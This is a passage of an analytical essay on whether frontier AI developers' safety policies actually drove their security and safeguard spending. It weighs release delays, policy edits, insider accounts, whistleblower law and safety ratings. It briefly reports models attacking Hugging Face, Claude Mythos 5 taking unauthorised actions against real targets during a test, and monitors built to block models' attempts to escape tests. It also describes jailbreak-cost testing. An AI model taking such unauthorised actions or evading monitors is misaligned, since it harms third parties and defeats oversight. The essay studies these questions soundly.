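The Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, and the company restored them on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026). Because the government forced the withdrawal, the dates alone are not evidence of caution by the company. The government later restricted OpenAI's models too, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a technology newsletter (Parekh, 2026).

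During those weeks, Anthropic finished a new classifier to block the jailbreak technique that had alarmed the government. The episode would therefore meet the check's requirement for completed protections, even though the company had not chosen the delay. Completed work shows that a pause was useful, but anyone applying the check must also find out who ordered the pause.

It has become harder to attribute a delayed release to a developer's own safety policy. Lawfare reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and that an executive order from June asks developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about this arrangement. A gap of a few weeks before an American launch may now reflect a request that neither side has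 made public. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious.

### Pauses after incidents

Two training pauses in the summer of 2026 had clearer causes. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real targets during a UK AISI test.

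Anthropic used the time to build a system that monitors a model as it works and blocks apparent attempts to escape a test. It also tightened access to its systems and now blocks most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. This last measure is similar to the egress limits it had installed under ASL-3, but stricter. Anthropic presented it as part of its response to the incidents, though an outsider who saw it only in a list of controls might have attributed it to the framework.

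Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A framework is supposed to make pauses predictable by defining their triggers in advance, but neither company appears to have cited a clause that triggered its pause.

### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three restraints in an essay. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable ones.

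Some early coverage confused the pretraining delay with the release pause. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the release pause has no end date. Models already on sale stay available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

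The stated purpose of the pretraining delay was to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. The evidence for the original date is weaker, because the planned November start seems to have become public only when he announced the delay.

In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would have required almost no sacrifice. Another commenter replies that a fake pause announced this publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but Anthropic would not have needed to lie if the pause fell in a scheduled gap.

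The release pause is harder to dismiss as evidence because it delays products. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the pause meant "pushing back some model launches" because the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. But Amodei named no models or dates, so outsiders can't tell how long any launch was delayed.

A delay is less of a sacrifice than the lost sales suggest if a company expects investors to welcome it. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced its six-week delay, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had listed only 11 days before, in an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have thought a better reputation was worth a six-week delay, or they may have been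 reacting to something else. One morning's trading is too little to show what the delay will cost.

The staff transfers look like a larger sacrifice than the delay, and they will continue past January. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Most came from the teams that build its models, so the company was giving up some of its capacity to build its next model.

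### Did the policy require the delay?

Anthropic's safety policy apparently did not require it to delay the training, and the company had not yet written a policy on delays. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the measures voluntary first steps towards legislation he would like to see, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". Anthropic's policy page, updated two days after the essay, still listed version 3.4, from July, as current, so no new requirement had come into force. In its October roadmap, Anthropic treats the pace of research separately from safeguards on particular models and promises a framework for that pace by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

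The policy could still have had an indirect influence. METR thought the July models might already have crossed its early warning threshold for AI-driven research, and leaders who shared that worry may have wanted better security in place first.

Their own convictions are a simpler explanation. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that recent months had convinced him that developers must slow down so that risk prevention could keep up. He was also willing to wait before the policy existed. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race.

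The most useful comparison is between periods when a company's policy changed but its leaders stayed, and there is also a rough example from 2026. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models unilaterally if it lacked the protections. In November, under the looser policy, it held models back anyway. This suggests that the leaders' worry, more than the written requirement, caused its delays. The comparison is far from a controlled experiment, because between February and November the models became much more capable and several attacked real systems.

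### How much the delay achieves

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the pretraining delay pushes dangerous AI capabilities back by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

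The 14-day wait causes a longer delay if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. In that case, the group expects it to delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that waiting slows researchers only a little because the previous model, which they continue to use, is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

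Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since he is considering Anthropic's lead over its competitors while they are estimating when a danger will arrive. But if the delay barely slows the company's research, it is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds and weaker evidence of commitment. The forecast does not address what more than 100 extra people can build in that time. The evidence to look for in January is a list of the controls Anthropic finished and, if the list is short, an extension of the delay, which Amodei said was possible.

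### When nothing is late

A safety policy that works perfectly as a forcing function causes no delay, because staff finish the protections before the model is ready. Karnofsky writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, and he doesn't think careful developers should slow down while others carry on. A series of on-time launches is therefore equally consistent with Anthropic's claim and with a company skipping or rewriting its protections.

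OpenAI's GPT-4o is the best-known case of a developer keeping its launch date while compressing its safety tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date, and that staff fitted the tests for catastrophic risks under its new framework into a single week. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI published its report on the tests, the model's system card, in August, almost three months after the launch. The tests didn't find a level of risk that would have barred release, so OpenAI may have fully complied with its framework. But a framework can do little to drive investment in safeguards if the developer settles the launch date before it knows the test results.

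Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. It published one in mid-April. That August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a pledge on transparency, and Google told Time that it was keeping its public commitments. Calling the release experimental let Google publish the card later than its users would have expected. The delay doesn't show that the tests were late, but for several weeks, while people were using the model, nobody outside Google could check whether it had applied its framework.

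### Checking for edits near a launch

A developer can also avoid a delay by changing what its policy requires. Such changes are fairly easy to check at Anthropic, which publishes a dated history of its policy.

| Policy change | What changed | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2024 (2.0) | Doubled the time allowed between rounds of capability tests, to six months | An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a week later |
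| March 31, 2025 (2.1) | Added a weapons threshold and split the one for AI research in two | Claude Opus 4, seven weeks later |
| May 14, 2025 (2.2) | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from ASL-3 security | Claude Opus 4, eight days later |
| April 2, 2026 (3.1) | Stated that Anthropic may pause even if the policy doesn't require it | Claude Mythos Preview, the same month |
| May 26, 2026 (3.3) | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Claude Fable 5, in June |
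| July 8, 2026 (3.4) | Made the AI research threshold harder to meet | Return of the withdrawn models, a week earlier |

A policy edit made near a model launch proves little by itself about whether the edit was meant to allow the launch. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy between late February and early July 2026, and it launches models so often that most edits will fall near a launch. The useful test is whether the model would have failed under the old wording.

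The insider footnote is the most likely example. Some staff had favoured a stricter reading of ASL-3, which would have forced Anthropic to postpone Opus 4 or launch it out of compliance. The change to the testing interval is a milder example. Anthropic said a longer interval would prevent rushed work, which may well be true, but it made the change after finishing one round of tests three days late, which it disclosed itself.

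Some cases stay ambiguous even with the full text. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the older AI research threshold. It decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, much like the one that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The report could be read as meeting the old requirement early or as a way to avoid admitting that the requirement applied.

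This check is best done with the marked-up comparison of old and new text, which Anthropic calls a redline, because a company may describe a consequential edit as minor in its summary. Anthropic's version history links to redlines for version 2.2 and for each version since 3.1. It has none for 3.0, the largest change, so readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves. Anthropic also lists recent threshold changes near the start of its August Risk Report, where readers can quickly catch any that the version history describes too briefly.

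The same check works for other developers, though it usually takes more research. OpenAI published a new version of its framework on April 15, 2025, and launched its o3 model the next day. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, and it allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such relaxation. California's law now requires large developers to explain material changes to their frameworks, so readers can compare the stated reason with the next model's test results.

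## What current and former employees say

Certificates, job postings and release dates show what a developer did and sometimes when, but rarely why. The people most likely to know are the managers who assigned engineers to work on a classifier, the engineers themselves and whoever approved the budget. A reliable account from one of them would be the most direct evidence of whether a safety policy caused the spending.

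Few of the insiders who have spoken publicly held jobs that would have shown them why their company spent money on security or safeguards. Before relying on a witness, a reader should check whether the person held such a job when the company made the decision. Many employees own shares, and some have signed agreements that limit what they may say. Specific accounts deserve more weight than general ones because other witnesses can contradict them. Statements against the speaker's own interest are especially believable because people seldom invent things that damage themselves, and American courts sometimes accept such statements second-hand for that reason.

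### Karnofsky as a witness

Karnofsky's post is the most detailed insider account of what a safety policy made a company do. He was well placed to observe events from 2025 onwards, when he advised the executive responsible for Anthropic's policy and teams brought him questions about what ASL-3 required. He was less well placed to observe how the classifiers began. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he says he started spending a lot of time advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted the policy, so around autumn 2024, and the company had already started a jailbreak bounty for unreleased safeguards that summer. He may be relying on what researchers told him when he writes that they prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy.

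He has a large stake in the answer. He helped invent these policies and had been pushing for the 2026 rewrite since February 2025. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so his household has a strong financial interest in the company's success.

Karnofsky concedes a lot, but some of his concessions help his case. His complaint that the ASL-4 and ASL-5 goals distorted the company's judgment also supports the new policy he was defending. Other admissions are more awkward for him. He accepts some blame for the emphasis on model weights, which he used to encourage, and he doubts that the jailbreak work was clearly worth the effort. Someone who only wanted to make the policy look good would probably have left these out.

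He also qualifies the claim by saying that such policies get most of their effect from employees who take them seriously. At a company with little interest in reducing risk, he expects a promise to pause to have "little to no effect". If he is right, the classifiers resulted from both the policy and the staff's convictions, and the same policy might achieve nothing at another developer.

Karnofsky's account deserves more weight than Anthropic's announcement. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in his position would have a 50% chance of writing such a specific and mixed account if the policy drove the classifier work, and a 20% chance if Anthropic would have done the work anyway. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, which would raise the probability that the policy drove the work from 50% to 71%. The ratio should be lower for security, where there are more rival explanations and his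 own verdict is mixed. An independent account from one of the researchers who built the classifiers would add more evidence than a second post by Karnofsky.

A statement from May 2024, long before the rewrite, gives him some support. Anthropic said that the policy's security targets had helped its security team "prioritize and motivate" changes, and that around 8% of its employees worked in security-related areas. But it expected that share to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, which sounds more like fear of theft than an effect of the policy.

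### Former OpenAI staff on security

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's short-lived superalignment team. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said he wrote a memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or key technical secrets. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and he received a formal warning for going to the board. He says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the warning was the reason it was firing him rather than warning him again.

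OpenAI told employees that it had fired Aschenbrenner for leaking, and a source gave the same reason to Woo and Palazzolo of The Information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI told The New York Times that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

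Aschenbrenner was dismissed and may hold a grudge, but he also turned down nearly $1 million in equity because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it. Fortune (2025) reports that he later turned his published predictions about AI into a hedge fund's investment thesis, so he now profits if investors believe them.

William Saunders, another member of the superalignment team, worked at OpenAI for three years and resigned in February 2024. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate subcommittee, he said that for long periods he or "hundreds of other engineers" could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4 (Saunders, 2024).

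OpenAI adopted its safety framework in December 2023, probably after Aschenbrenner wrote his memo and only about two months before Saunders left. Their accounts therefore mostly describe security before the framework. They are useful as a baseline, since hardly any other public evidence provides one, but neither man can say much about whether the framework led to improvements. Aschenbrenner's account also suggests that later spending may have happened because his memo worried the board.

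The two accounts aren't fully independent either. Jan Leike, another prominent critic, helped lead the superalignment team and managed Saunders for much of his time at OpenAI. The team had about 20 people, according to a review of OpenAI departures. Three of the company's best-known critics came from that one research team, and none of them worked in security.

Five sources told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared one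 doesn't contain model weights. Both accounts could be right, since a framework that emphasises weights might improve their protection and leave other secrets exposed.

One of the sources also said that in August 2026 a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure. This claim about resources is unusually specific, but it rests on one anonymous person. The move came within weeks of OpenAI discovering that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so the incident explains it much better than the framework does. OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme "doing its job".

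The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) relies on emails that two employees sent to executives months before the attack, warning that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The emails are stronger evidence than later recollections because their writers didn't know what would happen in July. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

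The emails fit Karnofsky's theory of why public goals matter. OpenAI's framework required little monitoring at that stage of development, so the two employees had no clear public commitment to cite against the launch date. At Anthropic, staff who opposed loosening a classifier could cite the company's ASL-3 report. This comparison is only suggestive, because OpenAI's executives might have ignored a written commitment too.

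### Complaints about research priorities

Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that OpenAI should devote much more of its effort to preparing for the next generation of models. He listed security, monitoring and alignment among the neglected subjects. As a team leader he knew what resources his group received, and he said it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is direct evidence about the budget for alignment research, but not about security or safeguard spending. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had much more safety work to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic, which gave him a stake in a competitor, but he made his criticisms before the move.

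Most later critics have said even less about security or safeguards spending. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for highly capable AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said in January 2025 that the pace of development terrified him. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought AI companies were racing irresponsibly towards systems that improve themselves, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). Even if these warnings are all correct, a company could still be spending heavily on classifiers and protecting its model weights.

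Mrinank Sharma could say much more about Anthropic's claim, because he led the company's safeguards research team, was first author of the original paper on Constitutional Classifiers, and probably knows why his colleagues worked on the classifiers. He resigned on February 9, 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic replaced its policy, and wrote in a letter to colleagues that they "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026) notes that he cited no specific incidents or decisions. The letter is no evidence that Anthropic underfunded safeguards, and the timing doesn't show that he objected to the rewrite.

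Former staff of Google and Meta have described other problems. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, testified at the same Senate hearing as Saunders that teams for responsible AI are "usually left out of the room" when companies make critical decisions (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). She left Google in 2021, before any of these frameworks existed. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025, alleging that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. Meta said it had dismissed him for poor performance. His complaint concerns the security of WhatsApp users' data, not of AI models.

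### Who speaks and who stays silent

Former employees who left angry have more reason to speak than those who left satisfied. Current employees usually praise their employer in public or say nothing. Security staff have another reason to stay silent, because describing a weakness can help an attacker, so the employees who know most about security budgets may be the least likely to discuss them.

For years, departing OpenAI employees also risked losing money if they kept the right to criticise the company. Saunders told the Senate under oath that OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, refused even though he expected to lose shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. After press reports in May 2024, OpenAI released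 most former employees from these terms and said it would not cancel equity they had already earned. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also banned criticism, and said those who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

The silence of former OpenAI employees before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were satisfied. Their silence since then is slightly stronger evidence, but they are still bound by confidentiality, and anyone who holds shares may lose money by damaging the company's reputation.

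Confidentiality remains a source of conflict. *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 for a "breach of trust" after they accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling confidential information. Koch, writing from the perspective of people who help whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of letting companies police themselves. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the firings probably discourage other employees from speaking up.

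Current employees can also be sincerely wrong about what their company will do. A commenter under Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy firmly bound the company. Some said Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy then dropped the unilateral commitment. If the commenter's memory is accurate, these employees misjudged the company, but their belief may have helped the policy work, since Karnofsky's theory depends on staff taking the goals seriously.

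### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bars developers from using contracts or internal rules to stop protected employees from disclosing catastrophic risks or violations of the law to the authorities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a suspected violation of the law. A large developer violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its own framework or makes materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. A smaller group, employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. The danger must be specific and substantial,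 with a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have large gaps. They exclude contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their safeguards. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although the employee can also sue for damages. The protections cover reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. An engineer who thinks the security team needs twice as many people may have no protected complaint unless the shortage violates the company's safety framework or creates a catastrophic danger. The law could therefore give the attorney general much better evidence without adding much to what the public knows.

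The law may have more influence inside companies. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and brief the board every quarter on reports and responses. Aschenbrenner says he got a formal warning for taking his memo to the board. This channel would have brought such a concern to the board automatically. If a developer's security spending rises after 2026, its board may be responding to these reports rather than to the framework.

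Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Unlike California's rules, it also protects their family members. US securities law protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against investors, and Anthropic's employees have had this protection since the company listed its shares in late November 2026. An employee who believed that Anthropic had seriously misled investors about its security could report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

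### Sworn testimony and court documents

Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, but it doesn't make a witness better informed. Saunders had seen OpenAI's access controls for himself. Helen Toner, who testified under oath beside him, had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, a month before the company adopted its framework. She praised the idea of the framework and passed on second-hand concerns about how well the company could comply with it.

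Toner also offered some support for the idea of a forcing function. She had heard people at several AI companies ask for "guardrails that we can point to" when they were under market pressure to move faster. Karnofsky says a public goal helps in the same way. But these people wanted rules from outside their companies, which suggests they did not find internal policies strong enough.

In October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing reported by AsiaOne, he used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. If that is true, it supports former employees' complaints that too much information was open to everyone at OpenAI. The charge is still unproven, and the case doesn't show what the company spent on security or why.

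The most useful documents would record what staff asked for and what leaders refused. In September 2026, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI for any recommendations from its Safety and Security Committee that the company had rejected or failed to carry out (Blumenthal, 2026). OpenAI can decline to answer a senator's letter, but refusing would be much harder in California's suit. For each control, the state could ask who was working on it before the framework mentioned it, who joined afterwards, and what reason managers recorded at the time. The answers would show whether OpenAI's framework changed its spending, but they wouldn't answer that question for Anthropic.

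## Combining the traces into one judgement

Hardly any job posting, certificate, bounty result, incident notice, release date or insider account could settle on its own whether a safety policy caused security or safeguard spending. Several weak traces can together make a fairly strong case, but only if the investigator counts each fact once and chooses the question before seeing the evidence.

### The order of work

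1. Write down a narrow claim, with dates, before looking at the evidence. "Safety policies drive investment" is too vague to fail. "Anthropic's policy gave it stronger jailbreak defences by May 2025 than it would otherwise have had" could turn out to be wrong.
2. Write down what would count against the claim.
3. Score each trace for existence (did the investment happen?), specificity (did it go to something the policy requires?) and cause (would it have happened anyway?).
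4. Group the traces that come from the same decision, speaker or dataset.
5. Give each group one likelihood ratio, multiply the ratios, and report a range.

The second step matters because many traces can seem to support the claim whichever way they turn out. Someone who believes the claim can credit the policy with getting protections finished early if a model launches on time, and with holding the model back if it launches late. An investigator who hasn't decided in advance which outcome would count against the claim will probably find support in both.

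Scoring existence, specificity and cause separately stops a vivid trace from getting too much credit. Anthropic's May 2025 jailbreak bounty scores well on existence because the company published the terms, and on specificity because it named the ASL-3 standard. It scores poorly on cause because bounties are cheap. If the claim is about cause, only the cause score should affect the likelihood ratio.

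### Traces that share a source

Job postings and headcount both follow from one hiring plan, so they are partly the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rise in security postings and a rise in security headcount, each taken alone, have a probability of 0.6 if the framework drove the investment and 0.4 if something else did. Each then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the two ratios gives 2.25, which would move even odds to 69%, but this counts the shared evidence twice.

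But a company that advertises more security jobs will probably end up with more security staff, whatever its reason for hiring them. Given that postings rose, the probability that headcount also rose might be 0.95 if the framework was the cause and 0.9 if it wasn't. The headcount therefore adds a likelihood ratio of only about 1.06. Together, the two traces have a ratio of about 1.58, which raises the probability that the framework was the cause from 50% to 61%.

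Investigators should generally estimate the ratio for each new trace as if they already knew the others. Few people can estimate such probabilities well, so it is easier to group related traces and give each group a ratio close to that of its strongest member. Anthropic's announcement and Karnofsky's post belong together because both appeared in February 2026 and explained the same rewrite. The press reports on counterintelligence hiring also count once, because Revelio Labs is the original source for all of them.

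Grouping the traces doesn't remove every connection between them. Anthropic chose to publish most of the evidence about itself, and if its choices make all the traces look slightly better than they should, multiplying them compounds the error. This is one reason to report a range.

### When silence counts

Missing evidence also has a likelihood ratio, which depends on how likely the company would have been to disclose the evidence if it existed. For example, if Anthropic had a memo that moved engineers onto the classifiers because of ASL-3, there might be a 2% chance that outsiders would have seen it. The absence of such a memo from the public record would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.98, which lowers a 50% probability only to 49.5%.

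Anthropic's roadmap is different because the company logs what happened to its dated goals. The chance of finding no entry a month after a deadline might be 5% if Anthropic met the goal and 50% if it missed. The ratio is 0.1, so a missing entry would lower the probability that Anthropic met the goal from 50% to 9%.

The lack of a mention is also evidence only if somebody has searched properly. The absence of ASL-3 from the few job advertisements quoted in the press is little evidence about the hundreds of others. If a search of the full archived text found no mention of it, that would be real evidence against the claim.

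### Published ratings

Several organisations publish comparative ratings of AI developers, which might save readers from having to combine the evidence themselves. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts on AI research and governance graded nine companies, using evidence gathered up to June 3. The index has 37 indicators in six domains. The experts decide how to weigh the indicators within each domain, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

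Several indicators concern safeguards, such as those on bug bounties, resistance to adversarial attacks on safety benchmarks, and protection against customers who retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Another, "risk treatment", covers what a company's framework promises on both security and safeguards. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot assess investment in protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. The index therefore provides almost no evidence about security spending.

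SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates only the text of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups, one of which, also called "risk treatment", covers security and safeguards. SaferAI's own researchers did the scoring, and two of them checked every score for consistency. They disclose a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to write its framework, which came third.

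FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests the safeguards themselves. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques, and tried several hundred thousand prompts on four models. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or hacking. The leaderboard doesn't cover the security of model weights.

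The table gives the latest scores from the institute and FAR.AI. SaferAI's scores are from the 2025 paper, which assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. The institute mentions a July 2026 update to SaferAI's ratings, which is a better source for comparing current frameworks.

| Developer | Institute: overall | Institute: safety framework | SaferAI: overall | SaferAI: risk treatment | FAR.AI: cost of a universal jailbreak |
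|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | 34% | 41% | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | 33% | 38% | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | 20% | 27% | Under $300 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | 21% | 20% | Not tested |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | 16% | 5% | $58 |

FAR.AI's figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI expects skilled attackers to find many more ways in. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that compares how models behave as autonomous agents, which has more to do with alignment than with security or safeguards. The closest thing to a security comparison may be an older forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, whose author guessed that OpenAI was slightly above RAND's SL2 and found it credible that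 Google DeepMind had reached SL2.

### What a high grade measures

A high grade from the institute or SaferAI mostly shows that a company has described good practices. Stelling and colleagues write that such grades may underrate a company with strong protections but sparse documents, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. The grades also depend on whether a framework describes a process, not on whether the process is good, so a company could score well with capability thresholds that are far too high to catch anything.

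The two developers with SaferAI's highest scores for risk treatment also made the two models that FAR.AI couldn't break. With only four developers tested, that match would happen by chance one time in six. Even a perfect measure of practice wouldn't show whether detailed policies caused strong safeguards, because worried leaders could be responsible for both.

The institute's grades may also be a poor measure of pressure on spending. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework was C in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, C+ in the December edition and B- in July 2026. Between the last two editions, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models unilaterally. If that promise was what put pressure on staff, the grade rose even though the pressure had fallen. The reviewers noticed the change, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios'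 *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. The grade may have risen because the new policy was more detailed and provided for outside reviews.

Both ratings reward openness. The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it admits that it is hard to distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. That indicator belongs to the information-sharing domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. Without that domain, Anthropic's score would fall to about 2.5 and OpenAI's to about 2.2, so the domain doesn't explain why Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI. Openness could still affect the other five domains, since the experts can only grade what they can see.

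In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told The Guardian that the institute's and SaferAI's reports did not take all of its safety efforts into account. In SaferAI's paper, Stelling and colleagues answer this kind of complaint. They argue that a framework is a formal commitment, whereas a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned, and that counting every publication would favour large companies that publish more. They also think companies ought to document these practices publicly, so they consider a gap in the framework a real fault. That is a reasonable way to judge accountability, but it doesn't show an outsider what Google DeepMind has built. The choice of material also affects the ranking. SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the institute, which looks at much more than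 the framework, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

SaferAI gives a phrase such as "we may consider" a lower score than a firm promise, but Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic has led him to think that policies which look frustratingly vague can have a large effect in the right company. Firm wording doesn't always bind a company either. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, the company replied that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Two outside critics, Mowshowitz and Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous, and no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

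The institute's and SaferAI's grades therefore have likelihood ratios close to 1 for any claim about cause, so leaving them out is simplest. Using both would also count some evidence twice, because the institute takes its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI. FAR.AI's results are more useful because a company can't improve them by describing itself well.

### Did the policy cause Anthropic's jailbreak defences?

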